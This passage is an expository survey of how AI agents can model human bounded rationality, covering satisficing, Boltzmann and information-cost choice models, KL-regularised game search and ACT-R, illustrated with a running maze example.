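# Modelling bounded rationality and limited cognitive resources in AI agents that act alongside humans

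## Why an AI agent needs a model of human limits

Bounded rationality is decision-making with limited information, time and computing ability. People make all their decisions this way. A driver picks a lane before she has weighed every gap in the traffic, and a chess player moves without following each line to its end. Economists and psychologists have studied such decisions since the 1950s. Engineers now have reason to study them too, because robots, cars and software assistants now act alongside people and have to predict what a person will do and infer what the person wants. These machines will do both badly if their designers assume that people choose perfectly.

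*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI partner should understand a person's goals, plans, beliefs (including false ones) and limited resources. It also argues that people, though not perfectly rational, are predictable enough to model. If their errors come from limits on memory, time or attention, a designer who knows those limits can predict where the errors will occur, rather than only allowing for random scatter around the best choice.

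The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* collects some measurements of human cognitive limits. George Miller put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items in 1956, and later work suggests it may be as small as four. People can track about four or five objects at once. Reasoning also reaches its limits sooner than one might expect. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined somebody checking whether just 140 independent beliefs are consistent. There are 2 to the power of 140 combinations of true and false, a number with 43 digits, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all.

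### From economic man to "good enough"

The older theory of choice left out human limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes its central figure, economic man, as having complete information about his options, foreseeing the consequences of each, and being able to do any calculation needed to find the best one. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who also helped found artificial intelligence, spent much of his career developing a replacement for this model.

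Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, broke the classical picture into four demands. The chooser must know every alternative open to him. He must know, or be able to compute, the consequences of each. He must be certain how he values those consequences now and how he will value them later. And he must be able to compare them, however unlike they are, on a single scale of utility. A chooser who meets all four can take the alternative $a$ with the highest expected utility,

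$$\max_a \sum_s P_a(s)\,V(s),$$

where $P_a(s)$ is the probability that outcome $s$ follows from $a$, and $V(s)$ is what that outcome is worth to him.

Simon's doubts went back to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds jointly and seemed to agree on the aims, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between upkeep and play supervision. According to the textbook, they should have balanced the marginal returns on the two. They could not, because nobody had a measure of what extra spending on either would produce.

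Simon set out an alternative in "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955), although the phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared two years later, as McSweeney notes in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon's chooser considers only some of the alternatives, sorts outcomes coarsely into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and gathers information along the way. Simon gives the example of a man selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price and must answer each offer before he sees the next. The seller takes the first offer that reaches his price, so he doesn't need a list of possible buyers or any probabilities. Simon called this satisficing and the acceptable price an aspiration level, which rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce.

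The same paper treated some limits inside a person's body as part of the environment in which the person chooses. An animal's top speed restricts what it can do, and Simon argued that a theory should treat computing capacity in the same way, as a given limit within which the organism does its best.

The economist George Stigler replied by treating search as one more cost, so that a buyer goes on comparing prices until the next inquiry costs as much as it is likely to save. On that account the buyer is still a maximiser. Simon had shown the formal equivalence himself, but he thought it was poor psychology, because the buyer would have to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation that was already too complicated for him. Many economists still write bounded rationality as maximisation under extra constraints and claim only that people behave *as if* they solved the problem, while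 Simon's successors want to model the procedure people actually use. Which approach suits an AI agent depends on what the agent has to predict. An "as if" model may be enough to forecast which product somebody buys, but it is less help in forecasting how long they will hesitate or what they will overlook.

### The best program for the hardware

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, pointed out that a chess program can be designed to find the right move every time and still be useless, because it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. The program could first work out which calculations are worth doing, but that also takes time, often more than solving the original problem.

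Their way round this is to stop asking for the best action, or the best train of thought, and to ask for the best program that a given machine can run. Write $M$ for the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ for the programs it can run and $\mathbf{E}$ for the environments it will meet. A bounded-optimal agent runs

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $V$ is the expected value of everything that happens when the program runs, its delays included. Some program always meets this standard, since the comparison covers only programs that exist for that machine. Take three decision procedures with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If an answer is due after 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second procedure and nothing else. A program that started the 7-second one would be caught with no answer.

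Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied the idea to people. Resource rationality is the hypothesis that people make the best use of limited cognitive resources, so that many errors are the price of saving effort. For a single decision, the resource-rational heuristic $h^*$ is the best of the set $H$ that a human brain can execute:

$$h^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of time and mental resources}].$$

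Effort spent on one decision counts against it because that effort is not available for later ones. People don't have to solve the equation before making a choice such as what to order for lunch. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved it for most everyday decisions and left people with simple rules that work.

Resource rationality is a much stronger claim than bounded rationality. Infinitely many possible minds have limits, and Lieder and Griffiths complain that researchers often use the term "bounded rationality" without saying which limit they mean. Resource rationality is the claim that people have the best of these limited minds, and its predictions sometimes fail. In simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of a set of dots is moving, people gather more evidence before answering than the best balance of speed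 and accuracy requires. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

Plain irrationality, by contrast, means making a worse choice than one could have made with the same information, time and effort. The economist Gary Becker used the term more broadly, calling every departure from utility maximisation irrational, and Simon observed in a footnote that his own bounded rationality was therefore "irrationality" in Becker's terms. It helps to separate facts about what people can do from judgements of how well they do it. It is a fact that a small child cannot run a mile in four minutes, but calling the child "a poor runner" is a judgement that needs a standard.

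Even with these definitions, some cases are hard to classify. *Modeling Human Behavior Part II* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) gives the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, as an example of faulty reasoning from mental shortcuts. Lieder and Griffiths list it among the fallacies that other researchers have explained as sensible adaptations to environments unlike the laboratory. An AI agent needs to predict whether more time or a better display would change what the person does, but it does not have to decide which classification is right.

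### A maze with two exits

To model such a person on a computer, researchers usually describe the task as a decision process. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, and an *action* is something the person can do in it. The *reward* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Fuchs and colleagues describe a traffic-light controller in these terms. Its state is the number of cars on each stretch of the approaching lanes, with a separate count of those waiting. Its action is the choice of which movements get the next green light, and its reward rises as pressure on the junction falls. Its policy turns the counts into a probability for each setting of the lights. In computational rationality, an approach closely related to resource rationality and common in research on human-computer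 interaction, researchers derive behaviour as the optimal policy given stated bounds on memory, perception or movement.

A person making a choice often sees only part of the state, a condition known as *partial observation*. A useful model has to distinguish this lack of information, as when a driver cannot see round a bend, from a lack of computation, as when a driver has a complete map but has not yet traced the shortest route.

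In a small example that isolates limited computation, a person stands in a maze and can see its layout. After subtracting the effort of walking, a near exit is worth 6 and a far exit is worth 10. The near exit is obvious, but finding the route to the far one takes some mental search, and the amount depends on the walls.

| Layout | Near exit | Far exit | Mental search to find the far route | Person takes |
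|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 10 | 2 steps | Far exit |
| Tangled | 6 | 10 | 8 steps | Near exit |

Economic man would take the far exit both times. Suppose an AI helper watches this person and has to decide how to help in the next tangled maze. The person may dislike winding corridors and really prefer the near exit there, in which case the helper should not interfere. The near exit may also have been a slip that is unlikely to recur. Or the person may never have found the far route, or may have judged that eight steps of thought were too many, and in either case pointing out the route would be worth 4. The two choices in the table fit all of these explanations, but the helper's best action depends on which one is true.

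The helper needs two kinds of model to work on this question, which Ho and Griffiths (2021) distinguish in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions*. A forward model predicts behaviour from goals and limits. Given what the exits are worth and how far the person will search, it returns the probability of each exit in each layout. An inverse model infers goals and limits from behaviour, and the usual way to build one is to run a forward model backwards with Bayes' rule:

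$$P(\text{goals, limits} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goals, limits}) \times P(\text{goals, limits}).$$

The formula shows how an error in one model causes an error in the other. If the designers leave limits out of the forward model, the helper can explain the choice in the tangled maze only by the person's goals, so it will tend to conclude that the person values the near exit more than they do. This mismatch between the human model an agent assumes and how the human really decides is called misspecification. Designers often relax the assumption of perfect choice by adding randomness, as in the Boltzmann model, where better actions are exponentially more likely. But randomness alone does not explain why the person would make a mistake in one layout and not the other.

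The problem is harder because people also model the machine. Ho and Griffiths note that people change their behaviour according to how they think a system works, and may expect the system to adapt to them in the same way. For example, a person who has learned that the helper always points out the better exit may stop searching.

### Three yardsticks

There are many candidate models of a limited person, and they differ in what they cost to build as well as in how well they predict. Domain knowledge is what the modeller must supply about the task and the mind before observing any behaviour. For the maze it might include the map, the worth of the exits and an account of what counts as one step of search. Sample efficiency is how little human data a model needs to reach a given accuracy. Fidelity is how closely the model matches people, and it has four levels:

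- **Choices.** The model picks each exit about as often as people do.
- **Pattern of errors.** It misses the far exit where people miss it, in tangled layouts, and not equally often everywhere.
- **Time and effort.** It takes longer where people take longer, and gives up where they give up.
- **Response to changed conditions.** It still predicts well after somebody moves a wall, raises the prize or hands the person a marked route.

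A model can match people's overall choices and fail on everything else. If half of a set of mazes are tangled, a model that takes the near exit at random half the time will match the overall totals perfectly but won't help predict what a person does in any particular maze. An AI agent most needs to predict how people respond to changed conditions, because the agent changes the conditions when it helps.

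Fuchs and colleagues describe a trade-off in modelling limited mental effort. Models that represent it can align better with how people perform tasks and allocate their cognitive resources, but they typically require domain knowledge that is difficult or expensive to produce, including a working model of the task and of the mind. They can also need many samples to learn. The survey concludes that no single approach suits every problem, a judgement based on a wide reading of the literature rather than on a common test.

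Ho and Griffiths give a reason to be more optimistic about data. When observations are few, a model with well-chosen psychological assumptions tends to predict better than a flexible learning system, but the learning system gains the advantage as data accumulates. The two positions can be reconciled, because the amount of data needed depends on what the modeller already knows. A modeller who knows the maze and how people search it may need only a handful of choices to estimate how much effort a particular person will make. One who must infer the steps of thought, and the effort each takes, from behaviour will need far more.

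## Models that treat human error as noise or habit

The simplest way to make economic man fallible is to let him miss the best option some of the time, and less often when a miss would cost him more. The Boltzmann model does this with a single parameter. If $V(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the person, the probability that the person takes it is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta V(a')}}.$$

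The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$, every action is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. A negative $\beta$ describes someone who tends to pick the worst action. Only differences in value matter, so adding 5 to the value of every option changes nothing. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. When a person makes a series of moves, researchers often apply the formula to whole paths, using the total reward along each path as its value.

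### Why reward learning adopted it

The formula follows from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, with the added assumption that the appeal of an option rises exponentially with its reward. Its popularity in AI owes a lot to reward learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that the formula can cover almost every kind of evidence a robot receives about a person's wishes. The designer has to specify the options the person was choosing among and what each option means for the robot's behaviour. For instance, somebody who switches a robot off has chosen to have it stop and stand still rather than carry on. Comparisons, demonstrations and a push on the robot's arm can be treated as choices in the same way, and the robot can then use Bayes' rule to learn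 about the reward from each choice.

A finite $\beta$ also lets the inference tolerate mistakes. If $\beta$ is infinite, every choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward, so a single slip can rule out what the person really wants.

Jeon and colleagues also justify the Boltzmann model in terms of bounded rationality. Suppose a modeller knows only that a person falls short of the best reward by some average amount $\epsilon$. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann model is the one with the highest entropy, which means it builds in no further assumptions. A larger $\epsilon$ gives a smaller $\beta$. From this they conclude that the model is equivalent to Simon's satisficing. This stretches Simon's term, because his house seller's choice depends on the order in which the offers arrive, and the Boltzmann model leaves out that search and keeps only the average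 shortfall.

The model is still standard. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, normally uses it with one fixed $\beta$ for all annotators and comparisons, according to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Economists and marketing researchers use a close alternative, random-utility models, which add random noise to each option's value and assume that the person picks the option with the highest total. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to noise models in general because people depart from the best choice in systematic ways.

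### One setting for every maze

The maze with two exits, worth 6 and 10, shows the problem. With $\beta = 0.5$ the probability of the far exit is

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5} + e^{3}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88.$$

The formula gives this answer for both the open layout and the tangled one, because it includes the values of the exits but not the walls. If a modeller fits $\beta$ by maximum likelihood to the person's two choices, one for each exit, the best fit is $\beta = 0$, which means the model describes a perfectly regular person as choosing between the exits at random with equal probability.

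*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes the obvious repair of replacing the constant $\beta$ with a function $\beta(s)$ of the state, so that a person can be reliable in one place and erratic in another. This helps, but with two options and any $\beta$ of zero or more, the probability of choosing the better option still never falls below one half. A low $\beta$ in the tangled maze can therefore make the person unpredictable there, but it cannot make the near exit the more likely choice. That would require a negative $\beta$, which means that the person is trying to do badly.

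Horter and colleagues vary $\beta$ from one comparison to the next to account for biases that many people share. Their example is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Most people pick the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. Random errors cancel out as answers accumulate, but shared errors do not, so more data only increases the learner's confidence in the wrong reward. The method uses a language model to estimate how likely each human choice is to reflect a bias, and lowers $\beta$ for the suspicious ones. In tests on training sets where the biased answer was chosen three times out of four, the resulting models preferred the unbiased answer more often than models trained the usual way. However, the biased labels were simulated,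 and a low $\beta$ only makes the learner discount a choice, without indicating which way the person erred or why.

### Copied options and repeated mistakes

The Boltzmann model also depends too heavily on how the modeller lists the options. If a walker has two equally good routes, one to the left and one to the right, the model gives each a probability of 1/2. If the modeller adds an equally good right-hand route that differs from the first by only a step or two, each route gets a probability of 1/3. The probability of going right therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although nothing that matters to the walker has changed. This happens because, under Luce's axiom, the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what else is available.

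Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this on people. They recruited 80 participants online and asked them to choose a route across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw a route on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. A second group of 37 saw the same two routes and two more on the right, equally long. Using the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, but 41% did. Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each route's weight by the number of similar routes around it. Their model predicts 47.5%, which the data did not contradict, though a group of 37 provides fairly weak support. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the others, which neither model predicted. The proposed method requires somebody to decide which features make two routes similar.

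The other failure involves people who repeat the same mistake. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A for four days. If her preference for a short walk is already built into the model, it still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first. They prove more generally that, under the Boltzmann model, the next action doesn't depend on past actions once the current state is known. In the maze, with $\beta = 0.5$, the model gives someone a probability of about five in a billion of taking the near exit nine times in a row. If someone does so, the model still gives the far exit a probability of 0.88 on the tenth visit.

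Their reply is to apply the exponential formula to policies instead of paths:

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward a person can expect from following policy $\pi$. This is the Boltzmann policy distribution. A person draws one policy and keeps to it, so each action is a clue to which policy it was. After four days on route A, policies that favour route A carry most of the weight, and the forecast changes.

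The space of all policies is far too large to list, so the method approximates it with neural networks. One network takes a situation and a random vector, and each vector makes it behave as a different policy. Training favours policies that earn high reward and differ from one another. The system then simulates thousands of games with policies drawn from this collection, and a second network learns from those games to predict a player's next action from everything the player has done so far. The method needs a simulator and a known reward, but no human data. The modeller must also assume how consistent people are, by setting in advance how strongly the collection favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same situation.

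Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in three kitchen layouts. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution predicted them almost as well as a network trained on many other people's games, although it could learn about the player only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

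This is good evidence that consistency was the main thing missing, at least in that game. But the method doesn't represent why a person makes mistakes. It can learn that somebody keeps taking the near exit in the tangled maze, but it doesn't account for the effort of thinking, so it gives no reason to expect the person to switch when a helper marks the far route on the floor. It also doesn't describe people who improve with practice, and neither does the plain Boltzmann model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann model is not a model of learning or exploration, and adds a separate assumption that the person's estimates of the rewards approach the truth over time.

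### Putting a price on leaving a habit

A different way to arrive at the exponential formula puts habit in from the start. Suppose a person comes to a decision with a default policy $Q$, the probabilities with which they would act if they gave the matter no thought. Thinking changes these probabilities to $P$, and the bigger the change, the more it costs. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive the cost from a picture of search. Somebody who draws candidates at random until one falls in a target set of probability $p$ needs $1/p$ draws on average. They require the cost to depend only on $p$, to be higher for rarer targets, and to add up when a person narrows the options in stages. Only a multiple of $-\log p$ meets all of these conditions. Applied to a whole set of choice probabilities, this leads to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard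 measure of how far one distribution is from another. The person's problem is then to choose $P$ to maximise

$$\sum_a P(a)V(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The first term is the expected value and the second is the price of departing from the default. To solve it, require the probabilities to sum to one, with a multiplier $\mu$, and set the derivative with respect to each $P(a)$ to zero:

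$$V(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)} + 1\right) - \mu = 0.$$

Rearranging gives $\log P(a) = \log Q(a) + \beta V(a)$ plus a constant that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials and normalising,

$$P(a) = \frac{Q(a)\,e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_{a'} Q(a')\,e^{\beta V(a')}}.$$

If the default $Q$ is uniform, it cancels, leaving the Boltzmann model. A very large $\beta$ gives perfect choice, as in the Boltzmann model, but as $\beta$ falls to zero, the person does what they usually do instead of choosing at random. This surely describes most tired people better.

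Suppose the person in the maze has a habit of taking the near exit nine times in ten. With $\beta = 0.5$ as before, the probability of the far exit becomes

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{5}}{0.1\,e^{5} + 0.9\,e^{3}} \approx 0.45.$$

This number comes from trading off average value against a penalty for departing from habit. Following the habit exactly has an average value of 6.4 and no penalty. Always taking the far exit has a value of 10, but a penalty of 4.6 reduces that to 5.4. Taking the far exit 45% of the time has an average value of 7.8 and a penalty of 0.8, which leaves 7.0, the highest result for any probability.

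Ortega and colleagues also describe a procedure that produces these probabilities without any optimisation. The person thinks of an option at random, with the probability set by habit, and accepts it with a probability that falls the further its value lies below an aspiration level. In the maze, with an aspiration level of 10, the person accepts the far exit whenever it comes to mind and the near exit about 14% of the time. This takes 4.5 tries on average with the strong habit, against 1.8 with a uniform default. The theory therefore predicts that people should take longer to decide when habit favours the worse option.

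A default policy also handles duplicate options. If the two right-hand routes share the weight that one route had before, the chance of going right stays at 1/2. Bobu and colleagues use a correction of exactly this form, in which the default gives a route less weight the more neighbours it has.

The maze is still unsolved, because a habit of 0.9 lowers the far exit to 0.45 in both the tangled and the open layout, even though the person takes the far exit in the open one. The default has to differ between the two layouts, but so far nothing in the theory makes it differ.

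### Rational inattention

Rational inattention, a theory from economics, explains where a default comes from. It assumes that telling situations apart takes effort. A person who does the same thing everywhere needs no information about where they are, while a person who tailors each action to the circumstances has to notice and process them. Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Resource-rational decision making*, measure this effort as the mutual information between situations and actions, which is how much one reveals about the other. The best policy has the same form as before, default times $e^{\beta V}$, but the default is now the person's own average behaviour across all the situations they meet, and it is derived as part of the solution rather than supplied by the modeller.

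Suppose a person has spent years in mazes where the near exit was worth 10 and the far exit 6 four times out of five, with the values swapped the rest of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy for this person has a default of 0.89 for the near exit, very close to the habit assumed above. They take the near exit 98% of the time when it is better, but take the far exit only 47% of the time when that one is better. Most of their mistakes therefore happen in the unusual mazes and result from a habit that works well in general. Bhui and colleagues explain perseveration, people's tendency to repeat earlier actions, in much the same way.

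For the original pair of mazes, rational inattention surprisingly predicts that somebody familiar only with these two will take the far exit every time. The far exit is worth more in both, so always choosing it requires no information about the layout and incurs no penalty. The theory penalises working out which situation one is in, but not working out how to get to the exit, which is the difficulty in the tangled maze.

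### Two experiments on the cost of planning

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, apply the information cost to the plan itself. A plan gives action probabilities for every place in the maze, including places the person has not reached yet. Its cost is the sum, over all these places, of how far the probabilities are from a uniform default. A person can therefore save effort by leaving parts of the plan vague. For example, somebody packing for a flight has to remember to call a taxi, but can leave the walk to the gate until they are through security. In the model, $\beta$ becomes a separate number for each place a person might think about. The model sets these numbers to maximise reward minus planning cost, taking into account that the person can plan again later. The layout now matters, because it is worth planning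 more definitely for places where a wrong turn would spoil the current decision.

In the first experiment, 50 people each worked through 50 small mazes on a screen, and the researchers timed how long they waited before their first move. They compared the model's planning cost with seven other predictors, including the length of the shortest path and the number of squares that a standard search algorithm examines. Planning cost was the strongest predictor, explaining on its own about 12% of the variation in average delay between mazes, while the search algorithm's count explained less than 1%. The simpler cost from Ortega and colleagues, which covers only the first move, added no detectable predictive power once the other predictors were included. The effort in these mazes seems to come from forming the whole plan, which a model that considers only one choice at a time does not capture.

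In the second experiment, sixty participants played 64 rounds. In half of the rounds their marker vanished for three quarters of a second, interrupting their plan, and reappeared somewhere else at random. People should react faster if they had already planned for the new place. The difference between the model's plans before and after the jump predicted reaction times well, and none of the rival planning measures did. But the distance of the jump was a stronger predictor, and including it in the analysis made the effect of the model's measure much smaller, though still statistically significant. Part of the delay may be the time people take to find a marker that has moved a long way.

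Both experiments measured time, and they show that people hesitate roughly where planning is demanding. The plain Boltzmann model cannot be tested this way because it does not predict hesitation. The experiments do not show that the same planning demands predict which exit people take.

### Search that stays close to human play

In chess, Go and similar games, researchers have enough records of human play to learn a default way of playing directly from them. The best earlier predictor of human chess moves was Maia, a set of neural networks trained to imitate players of different strengths. It proposes moves without searching ahead. Maia predicts well but plays worse than the stronger players it copies, presumably because they do look ahead. Programs that rely on search without human examples play far better than people and in ways people find strange.

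Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two. Their program explores lines of play one at a time, and at each position it follows the move with the highest score:

$$\text{estimated value} \;+\; c \times \text{human probability} \times \frac{\sqrt{\text{total visits}}}{\text{visits to this move} + 1}.$$

The second part draws the search towards moves that people often play but the search has rarely visited. After 50 lines, the program uses each move's share of the visits as its prediction. Other researchers had already shown that this common procedure approximately maximises value minus a penalty for straying from a default, much like the problem above. A larger $c$ keeps the predictions closer to human habit and gives less weight to the values the search finds.

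| Players predicted | Moves predicted by imitation alone | With search, at the best $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The gains in prediction are small but well outside the margin of error, and in chess they grow with the strength of the players, as expected if better players plan further ahead. The gain in playing strength is much larger, with the combined program winning more than 85% of its games against the imitation network alone. An earlier study had found that search made predictions of human chess moves worse. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to settings, since with a small enough $c$ their own program also predicted human moves less accurately than the imitation network alone.

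They then extended the idea to Diplomacy, a seven-player board game with simultaneous moves, in the version that forbids talking. Each player maximises expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the divergence from a default policy learned from human games, so $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the program predicted human moves about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it beat search without a human default by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. If every player's default is uniform, the method converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which every player follows a Boltzmann model and expects the others to do so too.

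These results support the general form, habit adjusted by value, more strongly than the maze experiments do. In chess, most of the accuracy comes from habit, since imitation alone reaches 53% and search adds about one percentage point. The program searches 50 lines for every player, so it does not estimate how far a particular player looks ahead, as models with an inference budget try to do.

### Where the default policy comes from

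The freedom to choose a default is also the theory's weakness. For any pattern of choices, and any values and $\beta$ the modeller picks, some default reproduces the pattern exactly. The theory therefore explains a person's behaviour only if the default is set independently of the behaviour being explained. The choice of default also affects what a machine learns about a person's goals, since a machine that assumes a uniform default will mistake a habit for a preference.

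A uniform default needs no data, which is one reason Ho and colleagues used it. A default learned from records gives the best predictions but needs a great many of them. The chess networks learned from roughly 10 million games for each band of players, and the Go network from about 73,000 professional games. Few people who might want a robot's help at home have that much recorded behaviour to learn from, and a default learned from many players' games describes the average player rather than a particular one.

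*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests that a robot could take people's defaults from social norms, which language models already have some information about. But it combines habit and thought differently. The person acts on habit with some fixed probability and otherwise follows a Boltzmann model. The difference shows when the stakes rise, for example if the far exit becomes worth 20. Under the information-cost model with the 0.9 habit, the chance of taking that exit then goes from 0.45 to 0.99, because a big enough prize overrides any habit. If the person instead acts on habit half the time, the chance goes only from 0.49 to 0.55. An experimenter could tell the two models apart by raising the prize, without running thousands of games.

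The designer can also write the default by hand. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, do this for an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a program or a design, and lets the user accept or reject each one. They assume that a user's unthinking response leans further towards rejection the more a suggestion departs from the current version, because a large change is harder to check. The probability of acceptance is

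$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\left[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)\right]}},$$

where $\Delta V$ is the improvement in the user's eyes, $d$ is the size of the change, $g$ turns size into difficulty, and $\rho$ is how much difficulty puts this user off. The assistant has to learn $\rho$ from the user's answers, and the most informative suggestions turn out to be ones that the user will probably reject. Small changes reveal little because difficulty hardly enters into them, and enormous ones reveal little because everybody turns them down. Zhu and colleagues tested the assistant only on simulated users, so the shape of the default remains an assumption about people.

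The same formula finally distinguishes the two mazes. Let $\Delta V$ be the 4 extra points that the far exit is worth compared with the near one, let difficulty be the number of mental search steps, and set $\rho = 1$.

| Model, with $\beta = 0.5$ | Far exit, open maze (2 steps) | Far exit, tangled maze (8 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Fixed habit of 0.9 for the near exit | 0.45 | 0.45 |
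| Default that weakens with each step of search | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| What the person does | Takes it | Does not take it |

The last model gets both mazes right because the modeller specified that one takes 2 steps of search and the other 8. It doesn't represent what the person does during those steps or why they might stop before the eighth.

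## Rules of thumb and cognitive architectures

The steps of a search are easier to count than to describe. The oldest way to describe them is to write down the rule of thumb a person follows, including what they look at, in what order, and what makes them stop. Suppose a larger maze has a board at the entrance that gives each of four exits a score out of ten on each of three attributes.

| Exit, in the order listed | Prize (weight 0.5) | Easy walk (weight 0.3) | Lighting (weight 0.2) | Weighted total |
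|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5.8 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 3 | 5.7 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7.1 |

A person who satisfices, like Simon's house seller, takes the first option that is good enough. If good enough means scoring at least 5 on every attribute, the person rejects exit A after reading its prize, finds that exit B passes on all three attributes, and takes it. A person using take-the-best compares the options on the most predictive attribute and turns to the next one only to break a tie. If that attribute is the prize, the person reads only the prize column and takes exit C. A person using full weighing multiplies every score by its weight, adds up the results for each exit, and takes exit D, which has the highest total.

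Full weighing uses all twelve scores, while satisficing and take-the-best use four each. A person who satisfices reads along the rows and a person who uses take-the-best reads down a column, so a record of eye movements could show which rule someone used even when both lead to the same exit. All three rules lead to the same exit if exit C is first in the list and scores 7 for its walk and 6 for its lighting.

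In take-the-best, no advantage on a lesser attribute can make up for a deficit on the main one. Ordinary expected utility theory has an axiom that excludes these absolute priorities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a numerical version of take-the-best must drop that axiom. If someone chooses routes this way, an AI helper that fits weights to their choices may therefore conclude that they hardly care about dark corridors, when they never looked at the lighting.

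People seem to switch between such rules. Fuchs and colleagues describe an experiment in which 200 online participants could uncover payoffs, at a cost, before choosing. The participants relied more on simple rules when one outcome was much more likely than the others or when little was at stake, and they put in more effort when the stakes were high.

Satisficing can also explain the choices in the original pair of mazes if the acceptable level falls during the search, as Simon thought it would when good options are scarce. Suppose the level starts at 9 and drops by half a point with each step. In the open maze, the person finds the far exit after 2 steps, when the level is 8, and takes it. In the tangled maze, the level reaches 6 after 6 steps, so the near exit becomes acceptable before the person has found the far route. This model gets both choices right. It also predicts that the person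 will hesitate longer in the tangled maze, and will take the far exit if a helper points out the route. The starting level and rate of decline are assumptions, though any drop between 0.5 and 1.25 points a step gives the same choices.

### Two systems without a switch

A popular account divides thinking into two modes. System 1 is fast, takes little effort and relies on shortcuts, such as judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. System 2 is slow and effortful and can combine several lines of reasoning. Someone who catches a falling cup uses System 1 because System 2 is too slow.

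This account is weak because it names two modes without specifying when a person switches between them. Fuchs and colleagues suggest only loosely that people use System 1 when a poor answer would matter little or a better one would take too much effort, and System 2 when the problem is too complex for System 1. The tangled maze meets the conditions for both, because tracing the route takes a lot of work (System 1) and the maze is too complex for a shortcut (System 2). The account can therefore explain whichever exit the person takes, but only afterwards. To predict the choice, a modeller needs a rule for switching and an estimate of how long each mode takes.

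### How ACT-R produces a choice and a time

A cognitive architecture is a program that models the parts of the mind that stay the same across tasks, including memory, vision and movement. The modeller adds what a person knows about a particular task. The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed one of the most widely used architectures, ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational). Its modules for seeing, remembering and moving run in parallel. A central system connects them through production rules, which have the form "if this is the situation, do that". Only one rule can fire at a time, and each firing takes 50 milliseconds by default.

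When several rules fit the situation, ACT-R chooses between them by their utility, which it learns from experience. If a rule has utility $u$ and leads to a reward $r$, after a deduction for the time the reward took to arrive, the new utility is

$$u_{\text{new}} = u + \alpha\,(r - u).$$

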